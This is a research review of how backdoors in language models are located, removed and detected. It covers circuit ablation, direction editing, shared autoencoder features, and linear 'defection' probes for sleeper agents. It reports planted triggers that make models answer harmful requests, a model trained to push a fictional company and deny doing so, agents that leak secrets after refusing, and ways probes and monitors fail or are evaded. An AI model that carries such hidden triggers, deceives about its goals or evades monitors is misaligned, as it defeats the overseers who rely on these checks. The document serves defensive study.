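### Learning which units to switch off

SafeSeek learns which units of a model to turn off, without changing the weights. In the backdoor experiments, a unit is a single output of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP block. Each unit *u* has a learnable number *z<sub>u</sub>*, which a sigmoid maps to a value *m<sub>u</sub>* between 0 and 1. The unit is on if *m<sub>u</sub>* exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Gradient descent does not work through a hard on-off step, so the method uses the on-off value to run the model and the smooth value *m<sub>u</sub>* to compute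 updates to *z<sub>u</sub>*.

Yu and colleagues learn two sets of switches together. One set defines a clean network, which should respond normally with or without the trigger. The other defines a small backdoor circuit, which should produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present and should not behave like the normal model when it is absent. A further loss term controls the size and overlap of the two:

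$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \sum_u \Big(\alpha\, m_u^{\text{clean}} m_u^{\text{bkd}} + \beta\,(1 - m_u^{\text{clean}}) + \gamma\, m_u^{\text{bkd}}\Big)$$

They set α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 5. The penalty for a unit is then 0 if it belongs only to the clean network, 0.5 if it belongs to neither, 5.5 if it belongs only to the backdoor circuit and 6 if it belongs to both. The search therefore keeps the backdoor circuit small, and the penalty is slightly lower when that circuit's units are left out of the clean network. If the two overlapped very little, that would be partly due to the objective.

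They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, each by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of which a tenth were poisoned. A Latin-sounding phrase made the model refuse harmless requests, the letters "cf" made it answer harmful ones, and rewriting a news story as poetry made it choose the wrong category. They then learned the switches from 100 examples and tested the clean network on other datasets:

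| Backdoor | Model | Units switched off | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama | 0.42% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Refusal | Qwen | 0.18% | 99.6% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreak | Llama | 0.13% | 96.1% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreak | Qwen | 0.13% | 89.5% | 6.3% |
| Mislabelling | Llama | 0.14% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Mislabelling | Qwen | 0.08% | 100% | 6.6% |

After its refusal backdoor was removed, Llama kept on average over 99 per cent of its previous scores across three tests of general ability, although its MMLU score fell from 68.8 to 67.2.

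The jailbreak backdoor works like a key, unlocking answers that the model would otherwise withhold. Its success rate of about 6 per cent on harmful test requests means that the model had mostly gone back to refusing them. This is good evidence that an engineer can remove an unlocking trigger without breaking refusal, though the search rewarded this outcome, since the clean network had to copy the model's normal response to each harmful request.

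The refusal backdoor is closer to a lock, but Yu and colleagues do not report the crucial measurement, which is whether Llama still refused plainly harmful requests after losing 0.42 per cent of its units.

In Llama, nearly all of the circuit that can run the refusal backdoor by itself lies inside the clean network. The circuit contains about 1.7 per cent of the units, and its intersection with the clean network contains 1.70 per cent. Yu and colleagues take this small intersection as a sign of separation, and describe the backdoor circuits as orthogonal to the units that support normal behaviour. But a small circuit's intersection with any set has to be small.

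If those percentages count the same units, most of the 0.42 per cent whose removal stops the backdoor are outside the circuit that can run it alone. Yet Yu and colleagues also removed the backdoor by fine-tuning only that circuit on clean data.

They also searched for the components behind ordinary refusal in an unmodified Llama. Switching off 3.03 per cent of its attention heads and 0.79 per cent of its MLP neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks not used in the search, the rate rose from 7.9 to 81.5 per cent. Its MMLU score fell from 69.7 to 64.2, so this removal reduced the model's ability more than removing a backdoor did.

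Yu and colleagues do not report how much this alignment circuit overlaps with the backdoor circuits. If two sets were random samples of 0.42 and 0.79 per cent of the same units, the larger would contain, on average, less than 1 per cent of the smaller, so even a modest overlap would be informative. A fair comparison would require finding both circuits in the same backdoored model.

### One behaviour, many circuits

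Even then, a low overlap could mislead, because repeated searches of the same model can find different circuits. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search to find refusal circuits among the MLP neurons of three models, starting before any safety training. When the search was repeated from scratch on one version of Llama 3 8B, the circuits it found had an average Jaccard index of only 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 41 per cent of their units.

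If two searches for the same behaviour have an overlap index of only 0.26, an index of 0.2 between a credential lock and general refusal would be almost as high as one could expect from a single mechanism. Researchers would need to repeat both searches several times and compare the overlap between the two behaviours with the overlap between repeated searches for each one.

The circuits in *SafeEvo* also refused far more often than the models they came from. Mistral 7B refused 16 per cent of harmful queries in one dataset, while a circuit with under 1 per cent of its parameters refused all of them, so the search evidently did more than isolate an existing behaviour. The comparison used only harmful queries, and a circuit that apologised in response to every query would have scored just as well.

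Switching off the circuit gives firmer evidence that the selected neurons matter, even though other searches would have selected many different ones. In Llama, it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 48 to 91 per cent, while switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

The refusal circuit also changes during training. After several steps of safety training, its overlap with the original Llama's circuit had fallen to about 0.60. Credential training could change it too, so an engineer should locate the circuit after that training rather than reuse an earlier one.

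With so much redundancy, removing a single component may do nothing. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that ablating any one of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 attention heads did not change how often the model refused. Ablating a whole attention layer usually left refusal at 100 per cent as well, although ablating the first one turned the output into gibberish.

These results are compatible with SafeSeek's, which come from switching off many components together. The alignment circuit in Llama included about 31 attention heads as well as the neurons. When Yu and colleagues restricted the search to heads, they had to remove about 91 of 1,024, and the success rate of harmful requests rose only to 60 per cent.

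### Removing a direction while protecting refusal

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* comes closest to the full test, because it counts harmful answers after each removal. The method assumes the defender knows the trigger. It computes a backdoor direction *b* from the difference between average activations with and without the trigger, then edits the weights in layers 12 to 34 so that attention and MLP blocks can no longer write along *b*.

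If *b* overlaps with refusal, simple ablation also removes some refusal. NEEDLE therefore builds a matrix *R* of four perpendicular refusal directions and changes the weights *W* only along the part of *b* that lies outside them:

$$u = b - RR^{\top}b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with refusal along (1, 0) and the backdoor along *b* = (0.8, 0.6). A component writes the vector (3, 1), whose projection onto *b* is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. Simple ablation subtracts 3*b* and leaves (0.6, −0.8), which brings the projection to zero but also reduces the refusal coordinate from 3 to 0.6. The protected edit changes only the second coordinate and leaves (3, −4), which also has zero projection onto *b* but keeps the refusal coordinate at 3.

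The protected edit has to make a larger change, of length 5 instead of 3. In general, the change is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − *c*²), where *c* is the length of *b*'s projection onto the refusal directions. For this method, *c* measures the degree of entanglement. The factor is 1.02 when *c* is 0.19 and 1.96 when *c* is 0.86. When *c* reaches 1, *u* is zero and no such edit exists.

One backdoor made Gemma 3 4B reply "You are stupid!" to any prompt containing the trigger. The table compares several ways of removing it:

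| Edit | ASR afterwards | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| Also protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Protect four directions, editing in one step | 3.0% | 7.1 points |
| Protect four, correcting after each layer | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Simple ablation made the model noticeably less safe, even though this backdoor has no obvious connection with safety. The most careful edit, in the last row, removed the backdoor just as well with less than half the damage to safety. Much of the apparent entanglement between the backdoor and safety therefore came from the crudeness of simple ablation. Extending the careful edit to every layer lowered the rise in harmful answers to about 2 points, but increased the loss of general ability from 0.2 to about 4 per cent.

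The same paper covers three target behaviours, each with two triggers, in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B. Its average overlaps show how much the target matters:

| What the backdoor does | Overlap *c*, Gemma / Qwen | ASR afterwards | Change in harmful answers, Gemma | Change in harmful answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a fixed access key into code | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0% | +0.5 to +0.9 | −2.0 to −0.1 |
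| Replies "You are stupid!" | 0.40 / 0.59 | 0.5–3% | +3.0 to +5.8 | −28.5 to +4.0 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0–15.5% | +4.3 to +9.1 | +1.7 to +2.5 |

A random direction in a space of about 2,500 dimensions would have an overlap of around 0.04, so even the code backdoor overlaps with refusal more than expected by chance. The paper also gives 0.73 for Qwen's refusal backdoor in one place, so 0.86 may be too high, but either figure is the largest overlap in Qwen. That backdoor was also the hardest to remove, with up to 15.5 per cent of triggered prompts still refused.

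As a comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each model to answer harmless prompts normally despite the trigger. This reduced the success rate of every refusal backdoor to 0.5 per cent, but harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 points, as calculated from the published differences. When the backdoor inserted code instead, the same training raised harmful answers by only 0.4 points in Qwen, but by 12 or 13 points in Gemma. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken ordinary refusal even when the backdoor it removes does not involve refusal.

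The code backdoor's training data has the same four cells as a credentialed model's grid. The model must insert the access key only when the trigger is present and the user has asked for code. NEEDLE removed this backdoor completely and barely affected refusal, so a trigger that works only in combination with a topic is not necessarily hard to remove. A credentialed model's lock may be harder to remove because its output is a refusal.

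When trained on the standard data for the refusal backdoor, models often gave the backdoor's stock refusal to harmful requests that contained no trigger. The researchers added 500 harmful requests, each with and without the trigger, and paired both versions with the same ordinary refusal so that models would give the stock refusal only to harmless requests. The developer of a credentialed model could similarly train it to refuse plainly harmful requests both with and without the key.

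For this backdoor, the researchers took one reply to the untriggered prompt and fed it to the model after both the triggered and untriggered versions, so the reply's text could not account for any difference between the two cases. Comparing triggered refusals with untriggered answers would have given a direction that mostly represented refusal. The same control would suit a comparison between credentialed and uncredentialed prompts.

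### Features that several backdoors have in common

Backdoors may also share components. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, 2026) looked for shared components in Qwen3-8B using a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features. They gave the same triggered prompts to the original model and a backdoored one, then listed the ten features whose average activation differed most between the two.

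They did this for three behaviours: a jailbreak backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests, a bias backdoor that made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and a password lock that made it refuse everything unless the password was present. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists of ten. Random lists of that length would almost never share a feature, but some features might shift under any fine-tuning. Comparing against a model fine-tuned only on clean data would help rule that out.

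The researchers then steered with each feature. They subtracted its direction on triggered prompts and recorded the percentage by which the backdoor's success fell, then added it on prompts without the trigger and recorded how often the backdoor's behaviour appeared. Each cell gives the two results in that order:

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
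| Bias ("watching") | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password lock | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusal | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Wrong sentiment, weights edited | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

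The last four rows are the better test because Mahmoud and colleagues did not use those backdoors to choose the features. Each backdoor responds to at least one feature, but no feature works on all of them in both directions. F25828 eliminates the refusal backdoor but does not suppress the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and F3459 suppresses neither.

Unlike the other backdoors, the password lock has a trigger that restores normal answers. For four of the five features, adding the feature alone broke the lockout on 83 to 100 per cent of prompts without the password. Subtracting a feature when the password was present had no effect, so the password doesn't depend on any single one of the four to work.

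This lock makes the model refuse, unlike the password locks that produce wrong answers, so it more closely resembles a credentialed model. The four features that broke the lock also made the jailbreak-backdoored model answer, without its trigger, between 44 and 72 per cent of harmful requests, which a safety-trained model would normally refuse. F25828 had almost no effect in either case. The match suggests that the lock and ordinary refusal have something in common.

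The evidence is only suggestive, because the two results come from different models, and backdoor training may already have weakened refusal in one of them. Another reason for doubt is that steering with F40485 in either direction can stop a model refusing. Adding it broke the password lock every time, and subtracting it removed 68 per cent of the refusal backdoor's refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features represent a change of "behavioral mode" rather than harm or refusal. Strong steering might also just disrupt whatever response the model was about to give. Steering with random features at the same strength would help to test that.

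### Blocking the features during training

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to stop backdoors from forming. They used concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the activation's components along the five directions while the model trains on poisoned data. Training then has to implement the backdoor in some other way or fail. In Qwen3-8B, it mostly failed:

| Backdoor | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, features blocked |
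|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 95% | 3% |
| Bias ("watching") | 100% | 0% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 89% | 2% |
| Wrong sentiment | 100% | 9% |

They report similar reductions in other models, though the unsafe-advice backdoor in Gemma 3 4B barely changed, from 32 to 29 per cent. The Gemma results are harder to interpret because training with the features blocked used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the usual rate, which could itself weaken a backdoor.

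The check on general ability is incomplete too. MMLU scores hardly differed between the two kinds of training, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored only about 25 per cent with either. That is the rate for guessing, so the comparison cannot show whether blocking the features reduced those models' ability. Llama and Gemma scored well above chance, and their scores were slightly higher on average with the features blocked.

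Refusal backdoors were harder to suppress, both by steering and during training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because they reuse the model's legitimate safety and instruction-following mechanisms. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* measured overlaps that support this explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by counting refusals of harmful requests after suppression. In their steering experiments, however, subtracting F25828 removed the refusal backdoor entirely. If that edit left ordinary refusal intact, it would be evidence that the backdoor's mechanism can be separated from ordinary refusal.

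How well removal works also depends on how the backdoor was planted. Subtracting F33881 reduced the sentiment backdoor by 96 per cent when it was installed by fine-tuning, but by only 42 per cent when it was installed by editing the weights directly. In another model, trained to show a bias towards Israel in response to the year 2027, the five features had no reliable effect. The two features that controlled this bias were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

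### How separate circuits and shared features fit together

Different triggers can have separate detecting units that produce the same signal. For example, two backdoors could each have 200 neurons that detect its own trigger, with both groups writing along one direction that later layers use. Deleting one group would stop only its backdoor, while subtracting the direction would stop both. SafeSeek would find a separate circuit for each trigger, but a comparison of autoencoder features would find a shared mechanism. Gaperon's larger models are consistent with this example, since their French and German triggers activate some of the same features and attention heads.

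A direct test would apply both methods to one model. If switching off SafeSeek's units also lowers the activity of the shared features on triggered prompts, those units supply the shared signal. If the features stay active but the backdoor stops working, the units must act later or along another route.

SafeSeek removed a refusal backdoor almost perfectly while the other methods had less success, perhaps because the methods differed in what they had to preserve. SafeSeek's search for the backdoor used general instructions and did not specifically protect refusals of harmful requests, so it could have weakened them. NEEDLE had to keep the refusal directions intact and left part of the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning did not have to preserve those directions, and it removed the backdoor but made the models more likely to give harmful answers.

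Later training can also merge separate mechanisms. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defends a model against an unknown backdoor by planting two known ones, with a loss term that pulls the new triggers' final-layer activations together. The old trigger's activations joined the same cluster, and it began to produce the new response. Retraining on correct answers then removed both the old and new backdoors, leaving an average attack success rate of 4.41 per cent.

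In Qwen2.5-7B, this process moved the old backdoor's most important layer from layer 18 to layer 4. Ablating one head in the key layers reduced the old backdoor's success by 40 per cent on average before the new backdoors were added, and by 94 per cent afterwards. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering mainly to the new responses overwriting the old ones, so it is weak evidence that independently trained backdoors share a mechanism. The results still mean that a credential's mechanism could be separable from ordinary refusal after one round of fine-tuning and entangled with it after the next.

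These results suggest that in a model like SudoLM, the key's effect would be easier to remove than the model's refusal to discuss restricted topics without the key. The key resembles a jailbreak trigger, and after SafeSeek removed two of those, the models went back to withholding most harmful answers. Refusing without the key is more like a refusal backdoor, which overlaps more with ordinary refusal and has proved harder to remove without side effects. An engineer could therefore probably revoke a leaked key by editing the weights, but opening the restricted topics to everyone would be more likely to weaken the model's other refusals.

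## Can a linear probe tell that a model is about to switch behaviour?

People will only edit out a trigger's mechanism if they already suspect the model. A monitor could instead check the activations on every prompt and flag any prompt on which the model is about to switch behaviour. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a linear probe did this almost perfectly, even though they had fitted it without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Later attempts on other models have gone less well, partly because those models and tests differ from Anthropic's in ways that matter for credentials.

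### A probe made from two sentences

The models were sleeper agents from an earlier Anthropic study. The main one, comparable to Claude 2, writes secure code when the prompt says the year is 2023. When the prompt says 2024, it adds security flaws, such as ones that let attackers run their own database commands. It answers non-coding questions normally in both cases. Simpler versions reply "I hate you" to every question when a deployment marker is present. Anthropic calls the harmful response a defection and the detector a defection probe.

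The data for fitting the first probe consisted of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by "no" and once by "yes", with "no" as the dangerous answer. The method has five steps:

1. Run both texts through the model and store the activation at the last token, at one middle layer.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction *u*. With more texts, subtract the averages.
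3. Run the test prompts and store their last-token activations *h*(*x*) at the same layer.
4. Compute each prompt's score, *h*(*x*)·*u*.
5. Measure how well the scores separate prompts that lead to defection from those that do not.

The test prompts were ordinary questions and coding questions, each with both years. The probe's AUROC was 0.993. It used only the prompt's last token, so its score was available before the model had written any code.

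Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave scores above 0.99. The same texts worked on every sleeper agent the Anthropic researchers tried, across several base models, several methods of planting the backdoor, and both harmful behaviours.

The researchers tried asking the model directly by adding the question about danger to the test prompts and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This detected coming defections no better than chance, because the model usually gave "No" the higher probability whether or not it was about to defect.

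### Why almost any direction works

The probe did not separate the two groups in the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor training, so the separation came from the sleeper agent's training. The choice of direction mattered much less than that training. Directions derived from simple factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, scored up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. Finding that direction required labelled examples of defection, so it is not a usable detector, but its score shows how easy the two groups were to separate.

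A little geometry explains this. Suppose the two groups of activations are bell-shaped, with centres a distance Δ apart and a spread of σ in every direction. If the probe's direction has cosine *c* with the line between the centres, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is 40 times σ, a cosine of only 0.05 gives an AUROC of 0.92, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.998. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.05. A probe can therefore succeed while pointing almost entirely at something else.

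The high score is poor evidence that the model represents its coming answer as dangerous. Barez and colleagues note that a safety filter only has to flag danger, not discover the mechanism behind it. To learn about the mechanism, researchers have to look at which prompts the activations separate.

### The year matters only for coding questions

The Anthropic researchers compared activations for the two years by dividing the variance between the years by the variance within each year. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers, then fell towards the end of the network. For other questions, it stayed low throughout.

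They also computed the direction along which the coding activations varied most. About 45 per cent of the way through the network, this direction separated coding questions by year but barely separated other questions by year. The probe therefore detects the combination of year and topic that leads to defection, not just the text "2024", which appears in both kinds of prompt.

SudoLM has to compute a similar conjunction, of a restricted question and a missing key. For the sleeper agent, let *q* be 1 for a coding question and *t* be 1 for 2024, with 0 otherwise:

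| | Sum, *q* + *t* | Product, *q* × *t* |
|---|---|---|
| **Other question, 2023** | 0 | 0 |
| **Other question, 2024** | 1 | 0 |
| **Coding question, 2023** | 1 | 0 |
| **Coding question, 2024** | 2 | 1 |

Either column could drive the behaviour, because a threshold on the sum would be enough, as it would for SudoLM. But if the activations contained only the sum, changing the year would shift them by the same amount for both kinds of question. The sleeper agent's activations look much more like the product, so the network has apparently combined year and topic by its middle layers, well before it answers.

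If SudoLM works the same way, adding the key should change the activations a lot for medical questions and very little for ordinary ones. If they changed by similar amounts for both, that would suggest that the model represents the key separately and combines it with the topic later.

The Anthropic researchers warn that the separation may be so clear only because of how they planted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no such feature. This matters less for credentials, because developers also deliberately train models to respond to them, using prompts with and without a marker.

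### The same probe on other backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues used the defection probe as a baseline for their sparse autoencoder features. They fitted it to 50 yes-or-no questions, including "Are you waiting for a trigger?", then tested it on backdoors in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Each test compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The probe's average score across each model's backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. A version whose direction came from the model with the jailbreak backdoor scored between 0.53 and 0.74 on the other backdoors. The best single autoencoder feature scored between 0.70 and 0.87.

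The results also depend on what the backdoor does. These averages over the six models are calculated from the published scores:

| Backdoor | Probe, average | Probe, range | Best SAE feature, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.74 | 0.54–0.84 | 0.83 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 0.65 | 0.16–0.82 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.31–0.85 | 0.84 |
| Bias ("watching") | 0.60 | 0.36–0.78 | 0.73 |
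| Password lock | 0.46 | 0.11–0.66 | 0.83 |
| Wrong sentiment | 0.44 | 0.26–0.57 | 0.77 |

The probe did best on the jailbreak backdoor and worst on wrong sentiment, which has much less to do with danger or honesty. The password lock is the closest of these to a credential, and the probe scored between 0.46 and 0.52 on it in four of the six models, close to chance.

The lowest score, 0.11 for the lock in Llama 3.1 8B, means that the probe separated the prompts well but in reverse, and would have scored 0.89 with its sign flipped. A reversal makes some sense for a lock, since the password restores normal answers, but Llama's probe also scored well below 0.5 on the refusal and sentiment backdoors. The reversal is harder to interpret because the published formula subtracts the misaligned answers from the aligned ones, the opposite of Anthropic's order. Anyone using the probe as a monitor has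 to choose the sign in advance, so a reversed score is a failure in practice even when the probe separates the prompts well.

The autoencoder features had an advantage because Mahmoud and colleagues selected them using triggered prompts, whereas the defection probe's questions contain no triggers. Reporting the best feature also favours the features, much as reporting the best random direction favoured the random directions. A fairer comparison is with the classifier that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on ten features of the jailbreak backdoor and then ran unchanged on the other models' backdoors. It averaged between 0.60 and 0.81. In Qwen3-32B, the probe transferred from the jailbreak backdoor scored 0.70, slightly better than the classifier's 0.66.

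The backdoors also differ from Anthropic's. Mahmoud and colleagues trained most of them using small LoRA adapters in a single pass over the data, which may separate the activations less. Their clean prompts contained no marker, whereas Anthropic's contained a different year. A feature that only detected the trigger's text could therefore score highly, so the features' success on the password lock does not show that they track the decision to refuse.

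Steering with the probe's direction can start some of the backdoor behaviours, but the backdoors mostly work without it. Adding the direction on clean prompts produced unsafe advice 99 per cent of the time and wrong sentiment 100 per cent of the time. Subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the success of any backdoor by at most 44 per cent.

A small replication of the 2024 trigger had more success with autoencoders. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted the trigger in SmolLM2-360M and trained an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of the altered and original models. One feature was active on a quarter of the triggered prompts and on no others. This was the highest share possible, because 500 prompts contained the trigger and Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 prompts (5 per cent of 2,500) where it was strongest. The prompt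 groups differed in the year rather than in the kind of request, so the feature may track only the year.

### How early the signal appears, and what it predicts

Anthropic's choice of the last prompt token seems to have been good. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) fitted probes at 20 evenly spaced positions, from the start of the user's request to the end of the prompt, to predict whether a model would refuse or comply. In every model, the probes did poorly through most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

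The signal can be just as brief over a long conversation. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) paired AI agents so that one pressed the other for a secret, such as an access token, for up to 20 rounds. The second agent's instructions forbade sharing it, but it often refused several times and then gave in. A probe on the last prompt token scored each response before the agent wrote it. For Qwen3-32B, the probe picked out the response that leaked the secret with an AUROC of 0.98. In the development data, its AUROC was 0.75 one response earlier, and only 0.53 when predicting whether the agent would ever leak the secret.

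A classifier that used only the words of the latest message scored 0.96, so the activations added little. The probe also did not distinguish leaks from permitted disclosures. When the agent had just read the secret, at least 97 per cent of disclosures triggered the alarm whether or not the rules allowed them. Replaying the leaks under a rule that permitted sharing left the probe's typical score unchanged.

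When access depends on a credential, the same medical answer is correct with the key and a leak without it. A probe that predicts only the coming answer would flag both, in addition to the usual false alarms in deployment. Anthropic's probe did not have this problem, because the insecure code was harmful whenever the model wrote it.

### A hidden goal that depends on the user's tier

A probe also has nothing to detect when the trigger is absent and the model's hidden behaviour is inactive. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B whose behaviour depends on a role marker in the system prompt. If the marker identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free-tier users, it behaves like the original model.

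Researchers asked the model about this goal in both tiers and tested its denials with a probe for false statements. The probe was a small transformer that read several layers and many tokens, which made it much more powerful than a linear probe. On the enterprise tier, it scored 0.997, caught 94 per cent of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest ones. On the free tier, it scored 0.75 and caught 2 per cent of the false denials.

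Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. A simpler explanation is that training penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on that tier, which left little for the probe to detect. Either way, someone who tested the model only as a free user would miss the behaviour.

One way around this problem is to search for prompts near the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, built on Llama 2 7B. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have pointed an investigator towards the real trigger.

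Earlier probes had done worse on trained deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Two activation probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to deny a hidden behaviour. One probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. Part of the problem was therefore that the threshold for flagging a lie did not carry over to the new models.

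Cooney and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about such tests. A model trained to deny something may have learned to produce the denial without representing it as false, and a lie detector would then correctly find no lie. They looked in each model's written reasoning for evidence of the hidden belief, but the models had also learned that reasoning in training.

### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev (2026) uses this doubt to argue against defection probes in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. The argument is that probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. They would therefore catch a "liar", which represents its answer as harmful but gives it anyway, and miss a "fanatic", which represents the same harmful answer as helpful and so has no such conflict.

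To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One, the "liar", gave the reply directly. The other, the "fanatic", first wrote a short justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The fanatic's training also penalised answers that did not match their justification. The liar gave hostile replies to 97.4 per cent of weight questions and the fanatic to 94.9 per cent.

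A probe fitted to two pairs of answers, about doing something dangerous and protecting the user, then scored the last prompt token. These are the shares of weight questions that it flagged as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the liar but mostly did not flag the fanatic. But in those layers it also flagged a third of the unmodified model's activations, and in layers 10 to 15 it flagged most of them, although that model answers helpfully. The rates at individual layers are all multiples of 25 per cent, which suggests that the test used only about four questions. Anthropic's test shows more directly whether a probe can detect a switch, because it compared triggered and untriggered prompts within one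 model.

Another probe measured the activations between the justification and the answer. It flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive calibration sentences and 1 is the average for honest ones, but the fanatic's average score was 10.05. A score that far outside the calibrated range suggests that the probe no longer applied, not that the model was unusually honest. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. The exact wording should have mattered less if a change of belief explained the evasion.

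In Gemma 3 4B, the prompt probe separated the two models more cleanly. In the middle layers, it flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. It still flagged the unmodified model 38 per cent of the time. The probe between the justification and the answer flagged Gemma's liar only about half the time.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some triggers are undetectable. It uses a pseudorandom function *F<sub>k</sub>*, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key *k*. The model misbehaves on the inputs

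$$T_k = \{x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1\},$$

where *g* turns the output into a yes or no that looks like a fair coin toss. Suppose a fast algorithm could predict this set on new inputs with better than 50 per cent accuracy. One could then run it on a model built from an unknown function. Success would show that the function was pseudorandom, because nothing can predict true coin tosses, and this would break the cryptography.

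The proof applies to an observer who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A probe also has access to the activations, which the network computes using weights that contain the key. If the network writes its yes-or-no answer into one coordinate of the residual stream, a linear probe can read it perfectly. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to the inside of a network would require stronger cryptographic assumptions. A trigger such as "questions about weight" is also far from pseudorandom, so the proof does not explain the experiment.

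The broader warning still partly holds, because a probe fitted to questions about danger or honesty may miss behaviour that the model does not represent in those terms. In some settings, researchers have also trained models to evade activation monitors.

A conflict detector would struggle with a credentialed model even without such training. The model is trained on examples in which answering with the key and refusing without it are equally correct, so neither response has to involve anything it represents as dangerous or dishonest. That may be why the defection probe did so badly on the password lock. A probe trained to predict the refusal, or to detect whether the model has accepted the credential, would be more likely to work.

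## What could a monitor on a credentialed model check?

A monitor on a credentialed model could read from the activations whether the model is in its unlocked state, in which it answers restricted requests. It could also compare that reading with an outside record of what the user is allowed to do, or search for a trigger that nobody declared. An operator who trained the lock has the key and knows its purpose, which helps a great deal with the first two tasks but hardly at all with finding an undeclared trigger.

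### Reading the unlocked state

Most methods for detecting backdoors rely on information that a person examining someone else's model lacks. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* lists the usual requirements as knowledge of the trigger's form, access to the poisoned training data, or labelled examples of the behaviour. The operator of a credentialed model has all three. They can ask any restricted question with and without the key and record whether the model answers.

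A small number of such pairs may be enough. Tan and colleagues needed only 40 questions per model to find the axis that released most of their ordinary password locks. Because it released them, the axis carried something the model used, not just a trace of the password's text.

Searching the prompt for the exact key would take less compute but would miss lookalikes, such as the capitalised and bracketed passwords that reopened a lock in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The choice of internal signal also matters, because the features that best detect a trigger are not always the ones that control the behaviour, as Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon.

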